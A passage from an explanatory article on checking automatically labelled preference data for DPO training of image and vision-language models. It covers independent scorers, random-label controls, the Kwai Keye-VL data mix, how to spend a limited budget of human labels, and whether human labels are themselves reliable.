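If human raters are too expensive, the developer can use a scorer that wasn't used for the labelling, preferably one with different training data and a different base model. A large gain on the labelling scorer with little or no gain on the independent one is a bad result. The evaluation should also cover skills that the labels didn't target, such as visual reasoning, which got worse under ordinary DPO in the tests by Qiu and colleagues.

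The developer should also measure the audited traits in the new outputs. In the invented example, this means counting illustrations among images made from prompts that don't mention a style. If the share rises from 20% to 60%, the model has probably learned the bias, even if its average score has improved. Counting at several points in training can show when the change began.

The final check is to train again on the same pairs with random labels. Suppose a benchmark score rises by 8 points with the scorer's labels and by 6 with random ones. Then only 2 points depend on which response the scorer chose, and the other 6 come from training on the responses themselves. Random labels gave about a quarter of the gain in the Syn-Pic experiments and about 60% in the caption experiment by Li and colleagues.

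Random labels can also make results worse. When Pham and colleagues replaced the judge's labels with random ones, ordinary DPO on the mixture scored 21.56 on PickScore, compared with 21.76 on the human labels alone.

### Where to spend human labels

The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) shows how one company mixed its sources. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, used this preference data for an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model:

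| Part | Samples | How the team made the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source | 400,000 | filtered existing multimodal preference data |
| Text-only | 90,000 | used in-house pairs without images |
| Re-constructed | 50,000 | kept known correct answers as winners and sampled wrong ones from open models |
| Human-annotated | 30,000 | had people rank responses from several models |
| Self-improvement | 10,000 | chose tasks the model did badly, with its own low-scoring answers as losers |

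The newly annotated part is about 5% of the total. Human feedback also influenced the self-improvement part by helping the team find the weak tasks. Reward models or fixed rules then picked the losing answers. The mix shows what Kuaishou considered practical, but not how much each part contributed.

A developer with a budget for 2,000 human labels might use the first 800 for the random audit. The developer can reuse those labels for Pham and colleagues' correction, which needs a random sample. The next several hundred are most useful where the audit found low agreement, such as on pairs of photographs and illustrations. The developer should reweight these extra labels before including them in the overall error rate, because they over-represent the hard cases. The remaining labels should be kept to compare the trained models.

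A developer may need only a small set of labels. Pham and colleagues' correction beat ordinary DPO with as few as 100 human labels among 5,000 pairs. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, 2026) reports that a text model trained on 1% of UltraFeedback, with extra responses labelled automatically, beat strong baselines trained on 10% of it. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so this result concerns the number of labels needed and doesn't test human labels.

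### Are human labels good enough to check against?

One objection is that human labels are unreliable too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Noisy Preferences* that a single overall choice between two images hides conflicts between criteria, such as beauty and accuracy to the prompt. One annotator may pick a beautiful image that misses part of the prompt, and another may pick a plain image that follows it. DPO then trains on one pair that rewards beauty over accuracy and another that does the reverse, and the two push the policy in opposite directions.

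*Learning from Noisy Preferences* uses automatic scorers to clean human data. Training starts with the pairs on which several reward models agree, and the resulting model then relabels the rest. Liu and colleagues report better alignment with human preferences without any new human labels. In one of Pham and colleagues' tests, training on the corrected mixture gave a higher PickScore than training on 5,000 human labels (21.71 against 21.61).

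But reward models learn from human choices, so their agreement may only confirm a bias that people share. The filter would easily pass a preference for attractive faces and could reject the accurate picture in the apple example.

Human labels are also easier to improve than a scorer's, because a developer can change the question people are asked. The *MM-RLHF* annotators scored helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics separately before giving an overall ranking, and experts sent poor work back for relabelling. An audit can also ask separately which image follows the prompt and which looks better. Several careful people can settle factual questions, such as the number of apples, but when the choice is a matter of taste, the developer has to decide whose preferences the labels should represent.
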